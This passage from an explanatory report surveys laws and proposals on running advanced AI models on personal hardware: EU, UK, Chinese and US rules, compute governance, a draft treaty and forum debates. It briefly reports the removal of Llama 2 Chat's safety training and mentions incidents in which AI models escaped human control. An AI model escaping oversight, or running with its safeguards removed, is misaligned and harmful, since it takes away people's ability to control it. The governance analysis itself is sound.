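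The exemption depends on what the person uses the model for. The law firm Freshfields describes the deployer's role as strictly limited to professional use, so a freelance translator who runs the same model for paying clients is a deployer even if she works from her bedroom. Being a deployer makes little difference for translation, because most AI systems carry no extra legal duties, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. Using the model to screen job applicants would bring much stricter duties, because the Act classes that use as high-risk. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties.

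### Publishing a model in the EU

Whoever publishes the weights has more legal obligations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material.

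Open-source models get a partial exemption. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the exemption removes only the first two of these duties. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that open-source providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and the license must let people use, change and share the model. A license that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify. Meta's license for its Llama models, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

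The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add models below that threshold to the group. Providers of these models must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token shows which models the threshold catches. The 27-billion-weight model described earlier takes about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it is a general-purpose model but falls well short of 10^25. MiniMax-M4, which uses 66 billion weights for each token, would reach 10^25 after about

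10^25 ÷ (6 × 6.6 × 10^10) ≈ 2.5 × 10^14 ÷ 10 = 25 trillion tokens,

a plausible amount for such a large model. The strictest duties therefore fall mainly on models too big for a gaming card. Distillation can change this, because the Act's introductory notes count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A small model that learned from an enormous number of a larger model's answers could pass the threshold even if its own training was cheap.

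Hobbyists who modify a general-purpose model are unlikely to be regulated as its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training computation. For the 27-billion-weight model, the threshold is 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 more than 300 years.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from the market. Such an order could stop a company from offering the weights, but it would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

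### Britain's ban on possession

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Making or possessing the images was already illegal, but the new offence lets police act even if they find only the tool.

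The offence covers tools made or adapted to produce abuse images, regardless of the model's size or general intelligence. This includes an ordinary image generator that someone has trained further to produce such images. Without that training, the generator does not become illegal to own just because a criminal could misuse it.

Even this narrow ban hindered safety testing, because a developer who checked whether an ordinary model could produce such images risked breaking the law by producing one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let approved organizations run these tests.

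The offence shows that a government can ban possessing a set of weights, not only selling or publishing them. A similar ban on highly capable general models would be harder to justify and enforce, because these models have mostly lawful uses and far more people would want them. Police would also have little reason to search the home of someone who used a model for ordinary tasks such as writing letters.

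### Stolen weights

American law has its own possession rule, which covers trade secrets, and a company's unpublished weights are likely to count as one. It is a federal crime to possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, if the person intends it to economically benefit anyone other than the owner and knows that this will harm the owner. A person who downloaded a stolen human-level model and used it to run a business could therefore be prosecuted. Someone who only experimented with it might not be, but the company could still sue.

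Companies have so far acted more against websites that host leaked weights than against people who download them. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers, leaked online. Meta asked websites to remove copies but did not pursue the many people who had them. If Byrnes is right that the weights of a human-level model would eventually reach the dark web, a law against possessing them might deter businesses but do little to stop private users.

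### China's rules for public services

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. The regulation exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Someone who runs a Qwen model on a home PC is not providing a service, so these rules do not apply to them.

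Home users still have some obligations if they share what the model produces. Since September 2025, people who post AI-generated material on Chinese platforms have had to declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove the labels that identify it. China's general censorship laws also apply to anything home users publish.

China blocks Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing model weights, so foreign models are harder to get there. People can use Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope instead. Since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, the block hinders home users less than American limits on exporting gaming cards do.

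### State laws on the largest American models

No U.S. federal statute regulates the private use of open-weight models in general. The most important state law is California's SB 53, which applies to developers. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, and the governor signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

California's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every developer of a covered model must publish a report when releasing the model and tell the state about serious incidents. The maximum penalty is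 $1 million per violation.

Under California law, publishing a model's weights counts as releasing the model, but the law doesn't forbid this and puts no duty on people who download them. A model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card is very unlikely to be covered by the law. One with 27 billion weights would need more than 600 trillion tokens of training to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, about 40 times what is plausible today.

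Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter. It prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a small home model could have been covered because of the model it learned from. Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which does not ban the release of frontier models on the basis of such a risk.

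Illinois has a law of this kind too. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, ranks it with California's and New York's as the three strongest in the country. California also requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. This makes theft less likely, which is one of the ways a company's best model could reach private users.

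### The export rule that lasted four months

The federal government briefly tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The limit on closed models would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open one.

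On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule would not have stopped an American from downloading or running anything. It might have given developers a small incentive to publish, since publishing would have removed the need for a license. The encryption rules of 2000 made a similar exception for public source code.

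Officials have kept their broader export powers. Congressman Ted Lieu said the Commerce Department had used these powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Both were closed models, so Anthropic could control who used them.

### The right to compute

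Montana has gone in the opposite direction. In April 2025 it became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, which protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Any government restriction on that ability must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety. American courts use a similar test for laws that limit fundamental rights, and few laws pass it. Legislators in New Hampshire and other states have proposed similar protections.

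If Montana's legislature banned home computers above a certain speed, a resident could challenge the ban under this law, but the legislature could also repeal or amend the law. The law doesn't protect residents from restrictions passed by Congress, because valid federal law overrides state law. It also doesn't require any company to publish a model. A Montanan has a legally protected right to run human-level AI on her gaming PC only if she can get the model's weights and her use of them is lawful.

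### The White House review leaves out open models

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for government testing of advanced models before release. Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The government gets 30 days to review each model. The framework expressly does not restrict open models once they are released.

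Taking part is officially voluntary. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that some in the industry still thought it risky to release a model without review. Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that the exemption seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It could also help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

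If they did, the review would have to come before the release, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Pending bills in Congress

Congress could replace this informal system with a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House. The table shows where the proposals most relevant to open weights, none of which had become law, stood in early December 2026.

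| Proposal | Stage reached | Main effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, December 3 | Approval required before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing, binding standards and liability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, July 23 | Developers must be able to shut their models down |
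| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | No release, open-source included, without taking part in federal testing |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Its requirements varied with the size of the developer and included outside audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls her version the least prescriptive of the three main proposals. Her version would probably add costs and paperwork to an open-weight release without stopping it, although all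 three proposals would let the government block a dangerous model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would have a larger effect because it requires approval in advance. A regulator reviewing a closed model can rely on the developer to watch for misuse and cut off customers. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do this, so the same model might be approved as a paid service but not for publication. Home users could then pay to use the model but could not run it on their own computers.

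The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described it as including civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months.

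Its liability rules may matter most for open models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company that sells access can monitor its model and switch it off, but one that publishes weights might have to pay for harm done by a copy it knows nothing about, possibly after a stranger has removed the safeguards. Unless the final text limits liability for copies that others have changed, some companies would probably stop publishing their most capable models.

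The Kill Switch Act raises a similar problem. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If that duty covered downloaded copies, no developer could meet it for an ordinary open-weight model, because a home PC can run one without an internet connection. The shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, applied only to models and copies under the developer's control, so it would not have made publishing open-weight models impossible.

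The oldest bill in the table, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the most explicit about open models. It would require developers of the largest models to give the Energy Department their weights, code and training data for testing whenever officials ask. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that a developer that did not comply could not release its model, even as open source. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the department would also prepare a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals for licensing and for continuous monitoring of AI hardware. A monitoring system could in principle cover hardware outside data centers, but Congress would have to pass another law to create one.

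### Attempts to keep out Chinese models

All these bills deal with developers. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, Hawley introduced a separate bill that could have made it a crime to download some models. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with no exception for private use, and downloading a Chinese model's weights could count as importing them. The penalties were those of export-control law, under which a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

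The bill has not passed either chamber. Prosecutors would probably have charged companies before individuals, and a court might have read "import" more narrowly or objected on free-speech grounds. Still, it is one of the few proposals in an American legislature that could have made it a crime to put an ordinary AI model on a home computer.

More recent proposals target particular users. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models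 as an alternative.

These recommendations would not stop a private person from running Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. If software companies dropped Chinese models to protect their government contracts, good support for those models might become harder to find in the United States. More investment in American open models could have a larger effect, one that benefits home users.

### How rules for developers reach home users

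Meta has responded to European regulation by restricting access to its models. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next models that handled images as well as text from the EU, because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The license for Llama 4, published in April 2025, denies people living in the EU the right to use the models directly. A hobbyist in France who runs Llama 4 at home breaks no rule on users in the AI Act, but she lacks the permission Meta gives to an American with the same PC.

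The practical effect was small because other developers published comparable models, but it would have been larger if every leading company had made the same choice. A rule for developers therefore affects home users most when few companies can build a given kind of model, which is likely when human-level AI first appears.

Because these rules use compute thresholds, they become less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a 2.8-fold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California passed its law would need about an eighth as many two years later, and a developer could publish an equally capable model without being covered by the law. Legislators could lower the threshold or replace it with a test of what the model can do. Otherwise the law will do more to delay the publication of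 models with a given ability than to prevent it.

### Arguments for and against binding rules

Supporters of binding rules think developers should not decide alone whether a model is safe to release. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for independent audits and mandatory government standards. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human control, and argued that voluntary agreements cover only what companies allow. This argument is especially strong for open-weight models, because their release cannot be undone. Rules for a few large companies also intrude less on private life than searching people's computers would.

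Opponents worry about losing the benefits of open models. The Business Software Alliance urged Congress to preserve access to these models, arguing that they reduce costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group represents software companies that gain from cheap models, but home users have similar reasons to want them, as well as privacy. Researchers also need the weights to check developers' safety claims.

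The cost of compliance is a weaker objection to laws with high thresholds. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can usually afford a safety report, and the smallest developers are exempt. The objection is stronger against licensing, because a long or unpredictable approval process can keep a model off the market even when its developer has done nothing wrong.

An American licensing law could stop Amazon from publishing the weights of its next model, but it would have little power over foreign developers such as Moonshot in Beijing. The government could order Hugging Face to remove Moonshot's models, but Americans could still download them from a site in another country. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months ahead of the best American one. Strict rules for American developers alone would therefore take little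 away from home users at first, but would lead more of them to run Chinese models, which the House chairs want to avoid.

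## Proposals and models for keeping human-level AI off personal hardware

Some researchers want governments to control the chips and research that AI depends on, instead of relying on rules for developers. They aim to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous model, so that people would have none to run at home, and few of them propose searching home computers. Prevention works only while training such a model takes far more computing power than an individual can buy.

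### Why compute governance targets data centers

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models. Chips are easier to control, for four reasons:

- Inspectors can find them. A leading training run uses thousands of chips in a building with a very large power supply.
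- Sellers can refuse to supply them, and a buyer who has one chip can't copy it.
- Officials can count them and calculate how many operations they perform.
- Few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs over 90% of data-center GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to equipment for enriching uranium. International inspectors have tracked uranium for decades, with some success, even though each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could similarly keep a register of AI chips, require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, or limit how fast chips exchange data so nobody could combine many of them into a training cluster.

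They recommend excluding consumer hardware from regulation as far as possible. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules for such chips would barely affect ordinary computer owners. As an example, they cite a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold in standard arithmetic would take about 1.2 million RTX 4090s.

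The exemption protects privacy, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance can't reliably reach someone who runs a few copies of a small model. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. They also know of no fundamental reason people couldn't train models on many linked gaming cards, although training across widely scattered machines wasn't feasible at the time.

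Better algorithms and cheaper chips will widen the gap in regulation, so one proposal is for society to use the large, regulated clusters to prepare defenses against AI that runs on unregulated machines. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) instead proposes extending regulation to algorithms, data and decentralized computing. That would cover more of the ways AI could reach a home, but it would give up the main advantage of regulating data centers, which is that there are few of them.

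### How abilities spread as training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) offers a simple model of how quickly the gap widens. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021. The cost fell because a dollar bought more operations and better algorithms needed fewer of them.

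This has two effects. More people can afford to train a model with a given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Anyone with a fixed budget can also train a better model, which they call the performance effect. For example, if a large company is the first to train a model that can find serious flaws in software, a smaller company can afford to do the same a few years later, and eventually a hobbyist can. By then the large company has used the same improvements to reach abilities that nobody else has.

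Pilz and colleagues don't put dates on this, but their assumptions imply a formula. If a dollar of training goes g times further each year, someone who spends S reaches an ability later than a leader who spends L by

ln(L ÷ S) ÷ ln g years.

Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better language-model algorithms described earlier gives a g of about 4. A company spending $10 million would be 3.3 years behind a leader spending $1 billion, and a hobbyist spending $10,000 would be 8.3 years behind. The hobbyist would wait longer at late-2026 prices, because a dollar buys less gaming hardware than it did in 2022.

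Gaming PCs actually trail the frontier by about one year on benchmarks, a smaller gap than in the model, because the model includes only what people train for themselves, while home users download weights that companies have trained in data centers. If developers stopped publishing weights, home users would fall much further behind but would still eventually reach any given ability. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous ability and its wider spread a "critical period", which governments can use to prepare.

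The leader's advantage also depends on whether better performance remains useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is worth little today. If ordinary office work has a similar ceiling, a home model could eventually do it as well as any model in a data center. But a slightly better model could stay valuable indefinitely in a lawsuit or on a stock exchange, where the aim is to beat an opponent.

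Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries secret. Higher spending and secrecy let these companies reach new abilities sooner, but don't prevent a hobbyist from later reaching abilities the companies already have.

### Would a stronger AI in a data center protect anyone?

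Pilz and colleagues hope that leading companies can use their advantage for defense, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models exploit them. Byrnes earlier considered a general version of this idea in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data center can run a far more capable one, so perhaps only the balance between them matters.

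Byrnes was unconvinced because some harms depend on what an AI can do in absolute terms. He thinks one or a few AIs as capable as von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new and deadly disease. A stronger AI elsewhere would help only if its owners used it to protect the public, and he gives three reasons why they might not:

1. Companies and governments might fail to coordinate.
2. Attack might be inherently easier than defense.
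3. The owners might not try.

He compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Many intelligent people and powerful institutions could work to ban it, but most do not, and some support it.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pilz and colleagues also expect some abilities to favor attackers. They warn that even an excellent protein model might not help find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which would make an attack harder whatever AI the attacker has at home. If those measures fail, they think governments may need to temporarily ban particular areas of research.

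The value of a stronger AI probably varies by type of threat. In computer security, a defender who finds and fixes a flaw first removes the danger, so a lead of several months is useful. In a pandemic, people would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, however quickly an AI designed it.

Byrnes also doubts that the largest investors will always be the first to develop human-level AI. Researchers run many more experiments on small clusters than on the biggest ones. If human-level AI requires a new kind of algorithm, a startup or university group might discover it and get it working on the machines they already have. A regulator who watched only the largest data centers would miss that work.

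### A draft treaty with a 16-chip limit

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. They are equivalent to about 48 RTX 4090s or 38 RTX 5090s by the chip score in American export rules. In a home, 38 RTX 5090s would need about 22 kilowatts for the cards alone. Ordinary gaming PCs are therefore far below the limit.

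It also makes illegal training slow. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years, to reach the training limit. Real training runs use well under half of a chip's full speed, so five years is more realistic.

Training the 27-billion-weight model described earlier takes more than twice the limit, so the treaty would have prohibited even a model that fits on a gaming card. But if efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, a developer could train an equally good model within the limit less than a year later. The drafters therefore also ban research on more capable or efficient AI methods, better AI chips, and training methods designed for scattered machines or consumer hardware.

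Under the treaty, individuals could keep their phones, laptops and gaming PCs and continue running models they had already downloaded. The treaty would mainly affect what they could get later. Its technical body could also lower the limits if algorithms improved despite the research ban, which might leave home users less room below them.

A treaty like this needs the United States and China to agree, and each would have to trust that the other wasn't training AI models in secret. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments shouldn't dismiss such efforts, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. It also identifies the specialized chip supply chain as an important source of leverage. Controls on that supply chain work best against large projects and would do little to stop an algorithm that needs only a few ordinary graphics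 cards.

### Could someone train a superintelligence on a laptop?

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, raised this weakness in a 2026 online discussion. He thought it was probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop, and that people who call for a halt to AI too rarely mention this. He still favored banning AI data centers, because today's methods are so inefficient that a ban could delay superintelligence by years or even decades. But he expected someone to build one eventually unless governments adopted controls far more intrusive than those on nuclear material.

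Scholl's claim is much stronger than Byrnes's estimate for a single gaming card, because it covers training as well as running, and superintelligence rather than human-level AI. Another participant gave rough figures of 10^13 FLOP/s for a laptop, 10^15 for a powerful future laptop, 10^20 for a large training cluster and 10^23 for a future one. He thought anyone confident that a data center could do the job should expect that a laptop could too, unless they had a specific reason to think otherwise.

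Based on these figures, the table shows how much efficiency would have to improve for a laptop to complete a cluster's 100-day training run in a year. It also shows how long that improvement would take at two of the rates reported earlier.

| Laptop and cluster | Improvement needed | At 2.8-fold per year | At 16-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future laptop, present cluster | 27,000-fold | 10 years | 4 years |
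| Present laptop, present cluster | 2.7 million-fold | 14 years | 5 years |
| Future laptop, future cluster | 27 million-fold | 17 years | 6 years |

These times are probably too short. They depend on the trends continuing far beyond the range anyone has measured, and on a laptop having enough memory for the model. Some past gains also appeared only at large scale. Nobody knows whether any of these clusters could train a superintelligence.

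Other participants objected to the comparison with the human brain, which is the main reason to expect such large savings. One said that evolution gives a newborn brain a head start. He doubted that a laptop could train a superintelligence from random weights, but found it plausible that someone could do so in weeks or months by starting with components that others had already trained. He compared this to growing a dangerous bacterium in a garage, which may be feasible for someone who already has the right strain. If he is right, controlling published weights matters more than controlling laptops.

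A different objection concerned current training methods. Trial and error on hard problems takes a great deal of computation, and nobody has examples of superintelligent work for a model to copy instead. The critic concluded that a laptop could do this training only if its program already contained most of the intelligence the training was supposed to produce.

Participants also distinguished between running a known algorithm and discovering it. One thought that researchers with a working superintelligence and ten years to study it could make it run in a single data center, but that discovering how to build it with so little computing power would be much harder. Byrnes's estimate also assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. Limits on data centers could therefore delay home AI for a long time, even if a laptop could eventually run it, provided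 nobody makes the discovery elsewhere.

### Habryka's alternative to surveillance

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, agreed that the computation required would fall if research continued. He disagreed that preventing this would require mass surveillance, because governments could stop the progress that makes laptops dangerous. They could halt chip development if more efficient chips were about to put superintelligence within everyone's reach, or restrict research on algorithms if better algorithms were about to do so. He thought such measures could hold for a hundred years or more.

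Habryka expected restrictions on large investors to be the main barrier to human-level AI on personal hardware. He was about 85% confident that independent researchers would not achieve it soon without industrial-scale investment. He also expected social stigma to help, just as few talented people want to spend their careers designing cheaper nuclear weapons. He thought progress would resume if the stigma or the rules collapsed, but he saw this as a political failure, not proof that only a police state could have prevented it.

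He also proposed that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only signed code. Phones and game consoles already work this way, and he doubted that the change would affect anyone's life much.

#### Objections about speech

One participant replied that the nuclear comparison understates how much speech governments would need to restrict. Few people want to improve nuclear weapons in their spare time, but many would want to work on AI algorithms. They can test an idea on a small computer and publish it in a few pages, so a ban would have to reach individuals as well as companies.

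Another pointed out that nuclear controls allow a surprising amount of research. Since the 1970s, physicists have studied how to separate uranium isotopes with lasers, which could one day make enrichment cheaper and harder to detect. As far as he knew, scientists anywhere could develop and publish the underlying techniques, and the authorities would intervene only when someone began building an enrichment system. His former doctoral adviser's textbook had a chapter on the subject but did not mention the danger.

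Habryka accepted this and proposed a similar line for AI. Researchers could work freely in related areas of computer science, but the authorities would intervene if someone tried to publish a method that made training twice as efficient. This would be harder to apply than the uranium rule because an enrichment system is a distinct machine, whereas a faster way of multiplying matrices helps with weather forecasts and computer graphics as well as AI. American courts have also treated source code as protected speech, so a ban on publishing algorithms there would face a constitutional challenge.

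#### Objections about general-purpose computers

Critics also thought that signed code would be more intrusive than Habryka suggested. Rules for $1,000 chips would apply to millions of owners, whereas nuclear rules apply to a small number of facilities. Manufacturers lock phones and consoles by choice, and anyone who dislikes this can buy an ordinary PC, but a legal requirement for every powerful chip would remove that option. One critic conceded that the rule would change little if people could still buy unrestricted general-purpose processors.

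That concession would leave a loophole, because AI doesn't strictly need specialized chips. In 2019 Beidi Chen and colleagues reported training one type of neural network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary 44-core processor than on a V100 GPU. Their method skips the parts of the network that barely respond to a given input. It works only for some networks and has not replaced GPUs, but restrictions on GPUs would give researchers a strong reason to pursue it.

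The price limit would also be hard to set. The RTX 5080 gaming card launched at $999 in 2025, just below Habryka's figure, and the memory shortage has since raised graphics card prices. A rule based on price could cover a card one month and exempt it the next. A limit on memory bandwidth, like the one for exports to China, would avoid this.

The authority that signs code would then have to decide which programs to approve. Video games and language models both multiply large tables of numbers, and modern games use small neural networks to sharpen their images. If the authority approved general programs for such calculations, people could use them to run unreviewed weights, just as approved iPhone apps can run weights that Apple has never reviewed. Otherwise it would have to review each new scientific, artistic or engineering program that uses a graphics card. Sastry and colleagues discuss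 a similar lock for AI chips in data centers, where several parties would have to sign each large job. That lock is much easier to manage because there are few such jobs.

One critic argued that a machine 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as a laptop could also be dangerous, and would hardly look like a data center. He expected AI training to fit on such a machine within 10 to 15 years if progress continued, and thought any serious cluster might then be enough, including those that film studios use for animation. Habryka thought governments could, without watching everyone, stop people from buying a million dollars' worth of unrestricted hardware, and that signed code would be annoying but affordable for other industries.

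Habryka conceded that a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency would change his view. He agreed that if people could already train dangerous AI on laptops sold in 2026, governments would have no choice but to take drastic measures. His plan is to prevent that situation from arising.

### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

How much a halt would slow AI progress depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on more chips. After Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers, Habryka guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, so a freeze would slow overall AI progress to about a quarter of its normal speed.

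A member of the team behind the AI Futures Model, a computer model for forecasting AI progress, tested this guess. The run used team leader Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and stopped growth in compute for both training and experiments. Its milestone was an "automated coder", an AI able to do all the coding at a leading AI company, which is narrower than human-level AI.

| Start of freeze | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
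|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The earlier freeze delays automated coding by about nine years and the later one by about one. The modeler explained the first result in steps. Ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. With compute growing two- to threefold a year, research output rises by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year from this source. Growth in the number of researchers adds a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. With a typical value from each range, the share due to compute is

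ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7.

A freeze therefore removes about 70% of the growth in research effort. The existing chips keep running, so algorithms improve almost as fast as before at first, then more and more slowly. Software progress averages half its normal speed over about 12 years. Because training runs also stop getting bigger, overall progress falls to about a quarter of normal speed, so three years of progress takes twelve.

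A freeze starting in 2029 would delay automated coding much less than one starting two years earlier. Developers would have had two more years to improve their algorithms and, at the same growth rates, would have four to nine times as much compute to work with during the freeze. Automated coding would be only about a year away, leaving little time for the slowdown to build up. The later freeze would still lengthen the next stage considerably, because the automated coders would have to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments.

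These dates depend heavily on the settings, and the modeler left out automation when explaining the result by hand. Another participant thought that the world already had enough chips for superhuman AI, and that ending all production would multiply the remaining time by only 1.3 to 3. Sanders's proposal is weaker than the simulated freeze because it would apply only to construction in the United States. By December 2026, the earlier start date was a few weeks away, and no government had adopted such a freeze.

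A freeze on data centers would delay the most capable models while gaming cards kept improving, so home machines would lag less far behind. Algorithms would also keep improving. If the 2.8-fold gain in training efficiency took two years instead of one, the computation needed for a given ability would still fall about 100-fold in nine years. This supports Scholl's view that data-center bans buy time, and Habryka's view that a lasting halt would also need limits on research and chips.

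Some people argue instead that building human-level AI early is safer, because fewer chips are in private hands and governments could control the technology more easily. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that argument. By January 2023, when he was writing, people had apparently bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly for gaming PCs, and he expects one such card to be enough to run human-level AI.

### Weighing the costs against the risks

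How much privacy people would lose depends on what officials need to see. A register of data-center chips reveals business information, which rivals or spies might steal, but little about private life. Sastry and colleagues suggest that future chips could report only whether a job complied with the rules. A home device can check a signature without contacting anyone, so it might not have to report anything. The check would mainly restrict freedom, because owners could no longer run whatever they liked. Governments would need surveillance if they also wanted to find the unlocked cards that people already had.

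Restrictions on research would have drawbacks even if everyone complied. More efficient algorithms reduce electricity use, make AI affordable for hospitals, schools and small companies, and help people who would rather keep their data at home. A ban would delay these benefits along with the dangerous uses. It would also make it harder for independent researchers, who can afford only small experiments, to study AI safety.

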